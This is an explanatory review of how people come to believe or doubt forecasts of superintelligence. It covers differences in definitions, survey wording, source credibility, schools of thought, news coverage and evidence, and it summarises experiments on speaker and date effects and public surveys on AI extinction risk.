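# Why people believe or doubt forecasts of superintelligence: the speaker, the school of thought, the news and the track record

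## What a superintelligence forecast claims and how belief in it is measured

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built such a system. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about the possibility in 1965, and for decades it interested mainly philosophers, novelists and a few computer scientists. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), observes that many of the largest AI organisations now treat human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade. Some of the people working towards human-level AI expect superintelligence to follow soon after.

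A superintelligence forecast attaches a date, a probability or both to the arrival of superintelligence. Company heads, prize-winning scientists, forecasting panels and campaigners all make such forecasts. Audiences accept some and dismiss others, perhaps because of the speaker, the speaker's school of thought (the shared assumptions and methods from which the speaker reasons), the news coverage or the evidence. Few researchers have studied superintelligence forecasts directly, so much of the relevant research is about AI or persuasion in general. To explain why people believe a forecast, researchers must first establish what the forecaster claimed and decide what counts as believing it.

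### Superintelligence, AGI and the effect of wording

Most forecasters expect superintelligence to follow an earlier milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, but they disagree about which humans it must match. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind set AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute gives the forecasters it surveys a much stricter definition. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could therefore meet DeepMind's definition years before it met the Institute's.

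The definition of superintelligence is no more settled, so people who forecast "superintelligence by 2030" could be predicting different events. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, defines it in *AI Futures Model* (2025) as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring a system that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sets a lower bar in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he applies the word to a system that can fully automate AI research. The AI Futures Project treats that as a separate, earlier milestone.

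The largest survey of AI researchers shows how much wording can matter. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 published researchers in the autumn of 2023, asking some about tasks and others about occupations.

| | "High-level machine intelligence" | "Full automation of labour" |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers |
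| People answering | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

Under both definitions, the researchers told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able, or nearly able, to do every job. Yet the answers are 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. The questions also differed in other ways. Before answering, people who got the occupations question had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and only people who got the tasks question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

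Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a probability or a date. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. The point at which machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. All of these results concern human-level AI or slightly beyond it. The survey didn't require respondents to imagine a machine that far outperforms people, and there is little reason to think wording would matter less in a question about one.

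Specialists also make this mistake. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn at length that definitions drive disagreement. Yet when they report the 69-year gap, they describe the tasks question with a much easier standard from an older survey, AI that can do most professions as well as a typical human. They make a more useful point when they explain that forecasters are predicting different stages. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 usually means that a capable system will exist somewhere, perhaps only inside the company that made it, while an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 is predicting when AGI will change the economy, so both can be right.

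### Four kinds of forecast

The simplest kind of forecast gives a date. In January 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, wrote, "I still have 2027 as my median year for AGI." A year later his median was December 2030, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to have happened as not, so someone whose median is 2030 sees about a 50% chance that AGI will not have arrived by then. Readers can easily miss this when a headline gives only the year.

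Other forecasters fix the date and state a probability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put a 60% chance on an AI system that could "autonomously build its own successor" by the end of 2028. Such a system would fall short of superintelligence but would be a step on one route to it. It is easier to hold someone to a forecast in this form, although a single miss at 60% would prove little.

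People often repeat a conditional forecast without its condition. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May 2026 how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The Institute then asked in what year this would happen, if it did, and the median answer was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. A forecaster with exactly these views would put the chance of AGI at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and at 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, by 2065. Her unconditional chance would reach 50% between those years, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what she believes.

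The condition can also be about what people decide to do. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". By "superhuman" they mean, roughly, so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. If governments or companies do choose to slow down substantially and no such system arrives in 2027, the forecast has not failed.

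The last type is the narrative scenario, a story about how events might unfold. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025 as their "best guess" at what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. A story has to happen in a particular year, and they chose the one they thought most likely, which was not their median. For example, a forecaster might give 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spread the remaining 45% thinly over later years. Her most likely single year would be 2027, but she would not pass even odds until 2029. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication, but the authors kept the story's date, partly "because it would be annoying to change", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Some newspapers later compared the old most likely year with newer median dates, which, as the AI Futures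 Project complained, made the authors' change of mind look bigger than it was. A scenario is a forecast only to the extent that its authors attach dates or probabilities to it, and readers who find the plot far-fetched may still agree with the dates.

### Arrival and harm

"Superintelligence will arrive" and "superintelligence will do great harm" are separate forecasts. A person can be confident in the first and reject the second, as many people in AI companies do. Expert surveys usually keep them apart. Grace and colleagues used one set of questions for timing and another for good and bad outcomes. Earlier, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts how long superintelligence would take once machines reached human ability. The experts gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Müller and Bostrom also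 asked about harm separately.

Surveys of the public are more often about harm alone, or about both at once. In 2024 Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked 1,026 Swedes whether AI development will or will not lead to "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control". About a third said that it will. What the rest believe is anyone's guess, because a "will not" can come from someone who thinks superintelligence impossible or from someone who expects it next year and trusts the engineers. In probabilities:

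P(uncontrollable superintelligence) = P(superintelligence) × P(uncontrollable, if it arrives)

A respondent who thinks superintelligence has a 90% chance of arriving, and that we have a 20% chance of losing control of it if it does, puts the combined probability at 18%. A respondent who reverses the two figures also gets 18%. Both would tick "will not", even though they disagree sharply about each figure.

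Many Swedes seem to have answered the question as one about danger. More of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence (33.9%) than expected computers or robots that can do all jobs as well as humans (28.4%), although superintelligence would seem harder to achieve. The two answers can be consistent, since a machine could outthink everyone and still be unable to do some manual jobs, and Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that their "all types of jobs" wording made people more sceptical. But when they sorted respondents by their pattern of answers, 65% of the group that expected mass unemployment and damage to democracy also expected uncontrollable machines, against 11% of the optimistic group. They left the all-jobs question out of that analysis, so the results don't show whether a neutral question about arrival would have split people the same way.

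### What researchers record as belief

Studies that report on "belief" in AI forecasts record at least four different things: the probability people state, whether they agree with a sentence, how concerned they are, and whether they support some policy. The Swedish survey, for example, measures agreement by having people choose between "will" and "will not". The example of Ingrid, an invented respondent who is a retired surveyor, shows how much one person's answers can differ across these measures.

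| What the researcher records | Question to Ingrid | Her answer | Belief, on this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | How likely is superintelligence by 2040? | 10% | Low |
| Agreement | "Superintelligence will exist by 2040." | Disagree | Low |
| Concern | How concerned are you about superintelligence? | Very | High |
| Policy support | Should companies have to prove that it is safe before they build it? | Yes, strongly | High |

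Ingrid can consistently put the chance at 10% and still worry, just as she insures her house against fires she does not expect. A neighbour who puts the chance at 90%, looks forward to it and wants no new laws would give the opposite answers in the table. If a speech makes Ingrid more worried but leaves her estimate at 10%, the speaker has not made the forecast more believable to her. A researcher who recorded only concern would still report the speech as a success.

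Each measure of belief has a problem. People who think an event is 55% likely and people who think it is 99% likely both answer that it "will" happen. Concern mixes how likely a thing seems with how bad it would be, and support for a law depends on what people think of lawmakers. Probabilities carry the most information, but only if everyone remembers what they are probabilities of. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would, by 2030, judge that AI had followed a "rapid progress" scenario. The average expert said 23%. The Institute first reported this as a 23% probability of the scenario, then corrected it after readers objected, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records. The two figures can differ because an expert could be nearly sure that about a quarter of her colleagues would pick that scenario and also nearly sure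 that they would be wrong.

Some researchers take several measures at once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026 and recorded how large people thought the risk was, how confident they were in that judgement, and how high a priority they would give to reducing it. Priority is close to policy support, though a person can call a problem urgent and still dislike every proposed law. The survey was about extinction-level risk from AI, so it too concerned harm.

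### Speakers and their credibility

The speaker at Harvard was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Kokotajlo are safety researchers, who study how advanced AI might go wrong. Company heads and founders such as Clark forecast the products of their own industry. Academic scientists include Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Forecasting panels, like the Institute's, pool the estimates of experts and often of superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Journalists mostly choose which of other people's forecasts to report. Campaigners cite forecasts to support action such as a pause or a ban. Many people fit two of these descriptions. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so a study could introduce him as a Nobel laureate or as a former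 Google employee, and the choice would in effect change the speaker its audience is judging.

Source credibility is psychologists' term for how believable an audience finds a speaker. Since the work of Carl Hovland and his colleagues in the early 1950s, they have divided it into at least two parts, expertise and trustworthiness. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) describes expertise as whether the audience thinks the speaker is able to make valid statements on the topic, and trustworthiness as whether it thinks the speaker is willing to say what is correct. Both are the listener's judgements and may be wrong about the speaker. A listener may also credit a speaker with one and not the other, for example by accepting that the head of an AI company knows more than almost anyone about what the next system can do, but suspecting that he would say much the same if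 he were trying to raise money. Source credibility also differs from the credibility of the medium, such as a newspaper or podcast, and from that of the message, which a listener can judge without knowing who wrote it.

Hovland and Walter Weiss attributed the same content to a credible source and to an untrustworthy one, and readers judged it very differently. They also reported a "sleeper effect", in which messages from untrustworthy sources gained credibility over time as people forgot where they had heard them. Their research was about persuasion in general and came decades before anyone polled the public about superintelligence, but it is a reason to check how soon after the message researchers measured belief in any later experiment.

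The speaker effect is the difference in belief when the same message carries different names. The Harvard survey could not have measured it, because everyone there heard the same speaker and had presumably chosen to come. People who seek out Soares already differ from people who seek out a company head, so a gap in belief between the two audiences may come from the listeners. If researchers randomly assign which name each person sees above identical words, the groups will on average be alike in everything else, and any gap larger than chance would produce must come from the name.

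## Four explanations of why a forecast is believed

People may believe a forecast because of who makes it, because it fits what they already assume, because it is the one they heard in the news, or because of what they have seen AI do. Each explanation has able defenders, but many of them were writing about other subjects, such as medical advice or American politics, so part of the question is how well their reasoning applies to superintelligence.

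### The speaker

The philosopher John Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer, but he has never examined the evidence. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he points out that he could look into any one such belief but not all of them. Some would require years of training, and he may lack the mathematical talent to understand relativity. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational, because a layperson can have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons, even if she could not follow those reasons herself. She needs to know only that the expert has made a long and systematic inquiry.

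Someone who hears a superintelligence forecast is in much the same position. The argument may depend on how computing power turns into ability, which she cannot check. She can judge the forecaster by his prizes, his job, what other experts think of him and what he stands to gain, and she believes the forecast about as much as she trusts him. Checking up on him won't free her from relying on experts. Hardwig thinks laypeople can spot only the more obvious quacks, and if she asks other experts whom to trust, she is relying on them instead.

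Hardwig was writing about what people should do, and whether they do it is a separate question. He also argues that experts deserve deference only where sustained inquiry helps to settle the question. Cardiologists see which patients recover, but nobody has seen a superintelligence arrive, so a critic could accept everything in Hardwig's paper and still doubt that anyone is an expert on the date. Experts also disagree. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks in *AI Timelines: Where the Arguments, and the "Experts," Stand* why they have reached no robust consensus. Hardwig admits that he has no solution for a patient whose doctors contradict each other.

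If people believe a forecast because of who makes it, the speaker's identity should matter most to listeners who are least able to follow the argument. If lay readers believed an unknown as readily as a Nobel laureate, that would count heavily against this explanation. If the speaker's name mattered just as much to machine-learning researchers, who can check more of the argument, it would still affect belief, but Hardwig's reasoning would not explain why.

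### The school of thought

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and predict that its effects on society will be large but gradual. Readers often contrast the essay with *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe the two as rival worldviews. Each combines assumptions, vocabulary, predictions and ways of interpreting evidence, and these support one another so well that people who hold the worldview can find it almost self-evident.

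On this explanation, researchers pick up their worldview from teachers and colleagues, along with a sense of which results count as progress. That worldview determines what they think is likely before they hear any particular forecast. They accept a forecast that fits it on little evidence and demand much more evidence for one that doesn't. Their worldview also shapes how they interpret new evidence. Suppose a company announces that its AI has improved its own design. Someone who expects AI to improve itself all the way to superintelligence will now expect superintelligence sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor would have little reason to change their forecast, because they think the main obstacles lie outside the system, where a better design cannot remove them.

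They don't even accept the usual form of a forecast. When *AI 2027* asks them what 2027 will look like, they say it will look much like 2025. When it asks for a scenario for 2035 or 2045, they decline to write one because they think the exercise makes sense only within the other worldview.

Experts can study the question for a long time and still disagree widely. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people did entirely remotely at the time. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. Different starting assumptions would explain this disagreement, though three people are weak evidence about schools of thought.

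Most of the public has no training in AI, but people can adopt assumptions from those around them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks lots of people "believe what their friends believe, or what has good epistemic vibes". For such people, a school of thought may be little more than a circle of friends, so it is hard to tell whether they trust an assumption or a speaker.

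If people's schools of thought determine which forecasts they believe, a researcher who knows someone's school should be able to predict which forecasts that person accepts, whoever makes them, and a single event should rarely change that person's mind. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, and that the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 should not have made anyone more sympathetic to it. Yet they noticed a surge of interest in their essay after that release and suspect that some readers had changed their minds. If most people's expectations rise and fall with each new product, deep assumptions do little to keep those expectations stable. It would also count against this explanation if researchers trained in rival schools predicted similar dates for superintelligence.

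### The news

People can only weigh forecasts that reach them, and most reach the public through journalists. Rasmus Nielsen was director of Oxford's Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, when he wrote *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He argues that industry sources lead much of the coverage of AI and that journalists often take their claims at face value. One reason may be that a company launching a product can offer reporters an event, an interview and something new to write about.

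Drama also matters because, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), bold claims are the best way to attract attention in technology. The article gives *AI 2027* as its example. Nielsen cites the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who complains that some journalists give too much space to the possibility of extinction. Neither industry access, which favours promises, nor drama, which can favour warnings, helps a researcher who expects slow and patchy progress.

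Newspapers' choice of whom to quote could mislead even a careful reader. Suppose that 10 of 100 researchers expect superintelligence within five years and the other 90 expect it much later or never. Newspapers quote each of the 10 nine times and each of the 90 once. Readers see 90 quotations on each side and conclude that the field is evenly divided. They have reasoned sensibly from an unrepresentative sample, even though every article may be accurate.

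The timing of news coverage and the neglect of past coverage add to the distortion. Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Columbia Journalism Review that news of a new technology often follows a hype cycle, which begins with expectations and promises. Nielsen quotes Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, complaining that news organisations promote AI in each boom without checking what they published decades earlier. Readers who never see the old forecasts can't use their failures to judge the new ones.

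If this explanation is right, public belief should follow news coverage even in months when little happens in AI, and a careful forecast that nobody reports should have no effect. The explanation would be less plausible if public estimates stayed steady through large swings in coverage, or if readers learned of forecasts the news had left out and kept their old view of what experts think. Comparing people who follow AI news with people who don't is a weaker test, because people who already expect a great deal from AI may seek out more news about it.

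### The evidence

Laypeople can judge some of the evidence for themselves. Anyone who has used chatbots for several years has seen them improve. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, bases a forecast on such observations. It argues that in many fields AI went from "dumber than a child" to "expert level" in a few years, and that the step from expert to better than any genius is smaller, so it should take less time, as it did in chess and Go. People who reason this way raise their estimates when they see an advance, and a forecast they once thought absurd begins to seem possible, whoever makes it.

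Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, has a more general argument that the speaker should matter little. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, he imagines a sprinkler that is on for 10% of the night and, while on, makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because night was only a clue to whether the sprinkler was on.

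He thinks an expert's opinion is a similar clue. If a claim is true, there will tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments will tend to convince experts. A listener who knows only that an expert is convinced can infer that good arguments probably exist. Once she has the arguments, the expert's opinion tells her nothing more:

P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

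Yudkowsky adds two qualifications. The listener must be able to follow the argument, since otherwise she hears only "impressive noises". And an expert is more likely to know of evidence on the other side, so his authority always carries some weight. With these qualifications, Yudkowsky hardly contradicts Hardwig, because he is describing people who can assess the argument and Hardwig is describing people who cannot. The remaining dispute is over how much of the case for a superintelligence forecast an ordinary person can follow. She can see that chatbots have improved but may not be able to tell whether they will keep improving for another ten years.

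In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2021) argues that groups with opposing views move in the direction of new information, and by about the same small amount. Many psychologists have held instead that people twist unwelcome evidence until it supports what they already thought. Suppose one group puts the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 60%, another puts it at 10%, and both watch the same impressive demonstration. If Coppock is right, they might move to 65% and 15%. If people twist unwelcome evidence, the doubters might fall to 7%. Coppock studies American political opinion, where people argue over policies more than dates, so his claim may not apply to AI.

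Evidence that persuades forecasters may not persuade the public. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that most people underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with unprecedented dangers. They think people respond more to harms they can picture, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Their aim is to mobilise people on AI risk, which is different from changing the probability people give to superintelligence. But if the same holds for probabilities, public belief will depend more on incidents and familiar products than on trends in computing power.

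If this explanation is right, visible advances should raise belief in every group, strong arguments should persuade more than weak ones, and attributing a full argument to a different person should make little difference to readers who understand it. A fair test has to include the argument, because readers given only a date have no reasoning to check. Even Yudkowsky's ideal listener would then have to judge the forecast by who made it.

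### One forecast from three speakers

Suppose the head of an AI company, a forecasting panel and a retired scientist with a famous prize all announce a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of belief.

| What decides belief | Company head | Retired scientist | Forecasting panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker | Gains belief for inside knowledge, loses some for having a product to sell | Gains the most belief, as an expert with little to sell | Gains little belief unless people know how the organisers chose its members |
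| The school of thought | People who already expect fast progress accept the forecast, and others reject it | The same people accept and reject it | Much the same, but people who think such forecasting meaningless also reject it |
| The news | Reaches the most people and so has the most effect | Reaches many people if he is famous or alarming | Reaches few people and has the least effect |
| The evidence | Belief depends on the argument he gives | Equal belief, if he gives the same argument | Equal belief, if it publishes the same argument |

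The company head's credibility is the hardest to predict. An opinion piece in Quartz argues that extreme forecasts help the industry, because investors won't put billions now into a technology that is decades away. Listeners who agree will discount his forecast unless they give more weight to his inside knowledge.

All four explanations can be true of the same person. Ingrid, the retired surveyor, hears the scientist on the radio because a producer chose him over the panel. She has always assumed that machines keep getting better, so his forecast doesn't seem absurd to her. She can't follow his remarks about training, so she relies on his prize to judge them. She has also watched a chatbot sort out her tax return, and without that she might have dismissed him. If any one of these had been different, she might have reached a different view.

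A simple poll cannot separate these explanations. If 50% of people believe the scientist and only 30% believe the company head, the public may trust the scientist more. But the scientist's audience may already have shared his assumptions, or the news may have reported his reasons and only a headline from the company head. Asking people whom they trust does not solve the problem, because what a speaker says can also affect how much people trust the speaker, as *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) points out. Someone who already expects superintelligence soon may decide that the company head is honest because he agrees with her.

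Polls can also make schools look more stubborn than they are. In the demonstration example, the two groups are 50 points apart both before and after watching it. A pollster who surveyed them only afterwards would see the gap and might conclude that evidence makes no difference, although both groups had responded equally to the demonstration.

Experimenters can measure the effect of the speaker by changing only the name attached to a forecast, and the effect of the evidence by changing only the argument. Every participant sees the forecast in both cases, so neither design can measure how much belief depends on which forecasts the news selects. The effect of a school of thought is even harder to measure, because no experimenter can randomly assign people to spend ten years among colleagues who expect superintelligence.

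## Experiments on what moves public belief

Experimenters have varied the speaker or the message on subjects from atomic submarines to AI's electricity use, and a few have tested warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Changing the speaker made a large difference when the audience strongly distrusted one of the sources, but almost none when both were respectable. Some messages changed people's beliefs a good deal, though changing only the date of a forecast seems to have little effect. None of these studies varied who made a forecast of superintelligence, so their results apply to such forecasts only by analogy.

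### Changing the speaker

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course identical articles and changed only the source named at the end. Five days earlier, the students had filled in what looked like a general opinion survey. It included questions about four current topics and about how far they trusted a long list of people and publications, mixed in with unrelated questions. One of the experimenters then came to the class as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets of four short articles, one on each topic. Two were attributed to sources that most of the class trusted and two to sources that most of the class distrusted. Afterwards the students gave their opinions again.

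Hovland and Weiss measured persuasion as the share of readers who moved towards an article's conclusion minus the share who moved away from it. The 61 students who attended every session gave 122 responses to articles under trusted names and 122 to articles under distrusted ones.

| Question | Trusted name | Distrusted name | Net change, trusted | Net change, distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should antihistamines stay on sale without a prescription? | A medical journal | A mass-circulation picture magazine | 22.6% | 13.3% |
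| Can a practicable atomic submarine be built at present? | J. Robert Oppenheimer | Pravda | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Is the steel industry to blame for the steel shortage? | A planning board's bulletin | A right-wing columnist | 22.9% | −3.8% |
| Will television reduce the number of cinemas by 1955? | Fortune | A film-gossip columnist | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| All four | | | 23.0% | 6.6% |

On average, a trusted name made a difference of about 16 percentage points. The students learned the facts about equally well, averaging 3.4 correct answers out of 4 for trusted names and 3.3 for distrusted ones, so they knew what Pravda's article claimed but did not accept it.

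This is a problem for the view that a full argument makes the speaker irrelevant, because every student had the full article. But a reader can follow an argument and still question its facts, and an American student in 1951 had good reason to question facts from the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Similarly, if a company head supports his forecast with results from unreleased systems, listeners might understand his reasoning but still have to decide whether to take his word for the results.

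The submarine article produced the largest gap, but it was about whether engineers could build such a submarine "at the present time", not in the future. Only the cinema article made a dated forecast, and the gossip columnist's net gain on it was slightly larger than Fortune's (5 of 30 readers against 4 of 31). Those numbers are far too small to show that speakers don't matter to forecasts, but all the experiment's evidence for a speaker effect comes from the other three questions.

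Four weeks later, Hovland and Weiss gave the students the same questionnaire again, without warning. Net agreement with the trusted sources had fallen from 23% to about 12%, while net agreement with the distrusted ones had risen from under 7% to about 14%. Forgetting who wrote what could not fully explain the change, because 55% of the students who had at first disagreed with a distrusted source could still name it. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students' opinions could shift once thinking about the topic no longer brought the source to mind.

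They did not expect this fading when people link a speaker so closely to a position that they cannot think of one without the other. So someone who distrusts Nate Soares might discount his warning for years, because he has written a book about it and she thinks of the two together. But she could forget within a month that a date came from an executive she barely remembers, and the date could begin to sound like common knowledge.

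Hovland and Weiss also lacked a group that read the articles unsigned, so they could not tell whether Oppenheimer's name had raised belief or Pravda's had lowered it. They attributed the difference mainly to readers rejecting the distrusted sources. If they were right, a Nobel laureate might persuade no more people than an unknown speaker, while a speaker with an obvious vested interest would persuade fewer. The experiment also does not separate expertise from trustworthiness, because Oppenheimer had a reputation for both. He had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and 94% of the students called him trustworthy, compared with 1% for Pravda.

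Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested a much milder contrast on a much larger sample of 2,142 Americans from the survey platform Prolific. One group read nothing. Four other groups, of about 430 people each, read a paragraph about AI and the environment that was either favourable or unfavourable and cited either scientific research or "a recent news article". The favourable paragraph included a forecast that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. The unfavourable one included a warning that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland.

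Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100. The group that had read nothing averaged 8.5, and the other groups differed from it as follows.

| | Scientific source | News source |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable paragraph | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Unfavourable paragraph | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the source altered the ratings by about 2 points at most, while changing the paragraph altered them by about 50. Brodeur and colleagues measured 14 outcomes in all, including views on regulation, subsidies and household appliances. The source made a detectable difference to only one, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge, where the favourable paragraph worked better when attributed to scientists. With 14 outcomes and two paragraphs there were 28 comparisons, and chance alone should produce one or two differences at the usual 5% threshold. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier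 experiment on home heating in which the framing of the message made a difference but the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness did not.

Before reading anything, the control group rated their trust in information from scientists at an average of 74 out of 100, and in information from the news media at 47. One reason this gap mattered so little may be that people who read in a news article that AI could cut energy use by 8% assume a scientist calculated the figure, and trust it more for that reason. Neither version named a person or used a source with anything obvious to gain. Brodeur and colleagues had planned to check whether participants' trust in scientists or the news changed their responses, but they left that for later work. They chose group sizes that could detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual spread in people's answers), so they could have missed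 a smaller speaker effect.

The two experiments are compatible if speaker effects depend on how different the audience thinks the speakers are. Pravda and Oppenheimer were very different sources, while a scientist and a journalist who reports on scientists are fairly similar. Listeners who think the head of an AI company is raising money may treat his forecast more like a claim from Pravda, while those who see him as an engineer describing his work may treat it more like one from the journalist.

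In an informal poll of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in its main round, participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. This doesn't show that people ignore experts, because the argument suggested that experts put the risk at only about 5%, and half of the participants had started at 11% or above. Someone who lowered their estimate from 20% to 12% after reading it would have moved towards the experts.

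The poll is therefore weak evidence about whether people trust experts. If the pollsters divided the main round evenly, only about 45 people saw each argument, so the ranking of the arguments is unreliable too. In a better test, the pollsters would have told one group that experts think 5% and another that experts think 40%, then checked whether the second group ended with higher estimates. That would measure the effect of the experts' numbers. To measure how much the word "experts" added, they would also need to show other groups the same numbers without attribution.

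### Changing the date

Forecasts of superintelligence usually center on a date. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of changing only the date in a forecast about jobs. They told three groups of American adults that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses, and gave the year as 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group received no timeline. The experiment had 2,440 participants.

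The abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports that forecasts with nearer dates generally did not make people more concerned about job losses, and did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the fourth group, but their policy preferences were no different.

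UC Merced's longer account, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is unclear about which forecast date raised worry. It first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. The first statement is hard to reconcile with the abstract. The second does not necessarily mean that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 forecast did.

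Suppose, using invented numbers, that the forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2060 raised worry by 3, 4 and 6 points compared with no forecast, and that chance could easily produce a difference of up to 5 points between any two groups. Only the 2060 forecast would differ significantly from no forecast, but the 3-point gap between the 2060 and 2026 groups could easily be chance. To conclude that a distant date is more worrying than a near one, a researcher would have to compare those two groups directly.

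The suggestion that people found 2060 more credible is also a guess. UC Merced lists the credibility of expert forecasts among the things the design did not test. As Ingrid's answers illustrated, how worried people are does not show how credible they find a forecast.

Menon and Zhang also asked participants when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's. According to the university's account, the forecasts did not meaningfully change the answers. If participants had simply accepted the unnamed experts' 2026 forecast, they should have given dates near 2026, at least for other people's jobs, but most apparently did not. They may have disbelieved the forecast, or they may have believed that AI would be able to do the work by then but expected employers to take decades to use it.

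Menon and Zhang asked about automation, which can stop well short of superintelligence. They asked in early 2024, when 2026 was two years away. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, and people who have seen this might find a two-year forecast easier to believe today, so the experiment is worth repeating.

### Articles, videos and a public talk

Several researchers have tested richer messages by asking the same people for an estimate before and after. All of these studies concern extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI, so the estimates combine how likely superintelligence is to arrive with how likely it is to cause harm.

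The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, saw a news article or a video, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also ranked events that might cause extinction, before and after, and on average 40% of them moved AI up their list or added it. That share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video, and videos had more effect than articles.

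Adding AI to the list is weak evidence of a change of mind, because anyone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will easily think of AI when asked about extinction. The Observatory also had no control group answering the same questions before and after an unrelated video. Participants could presumably guess what the researchers hoped to find. The Observatory did not follow up with them, though it cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted.

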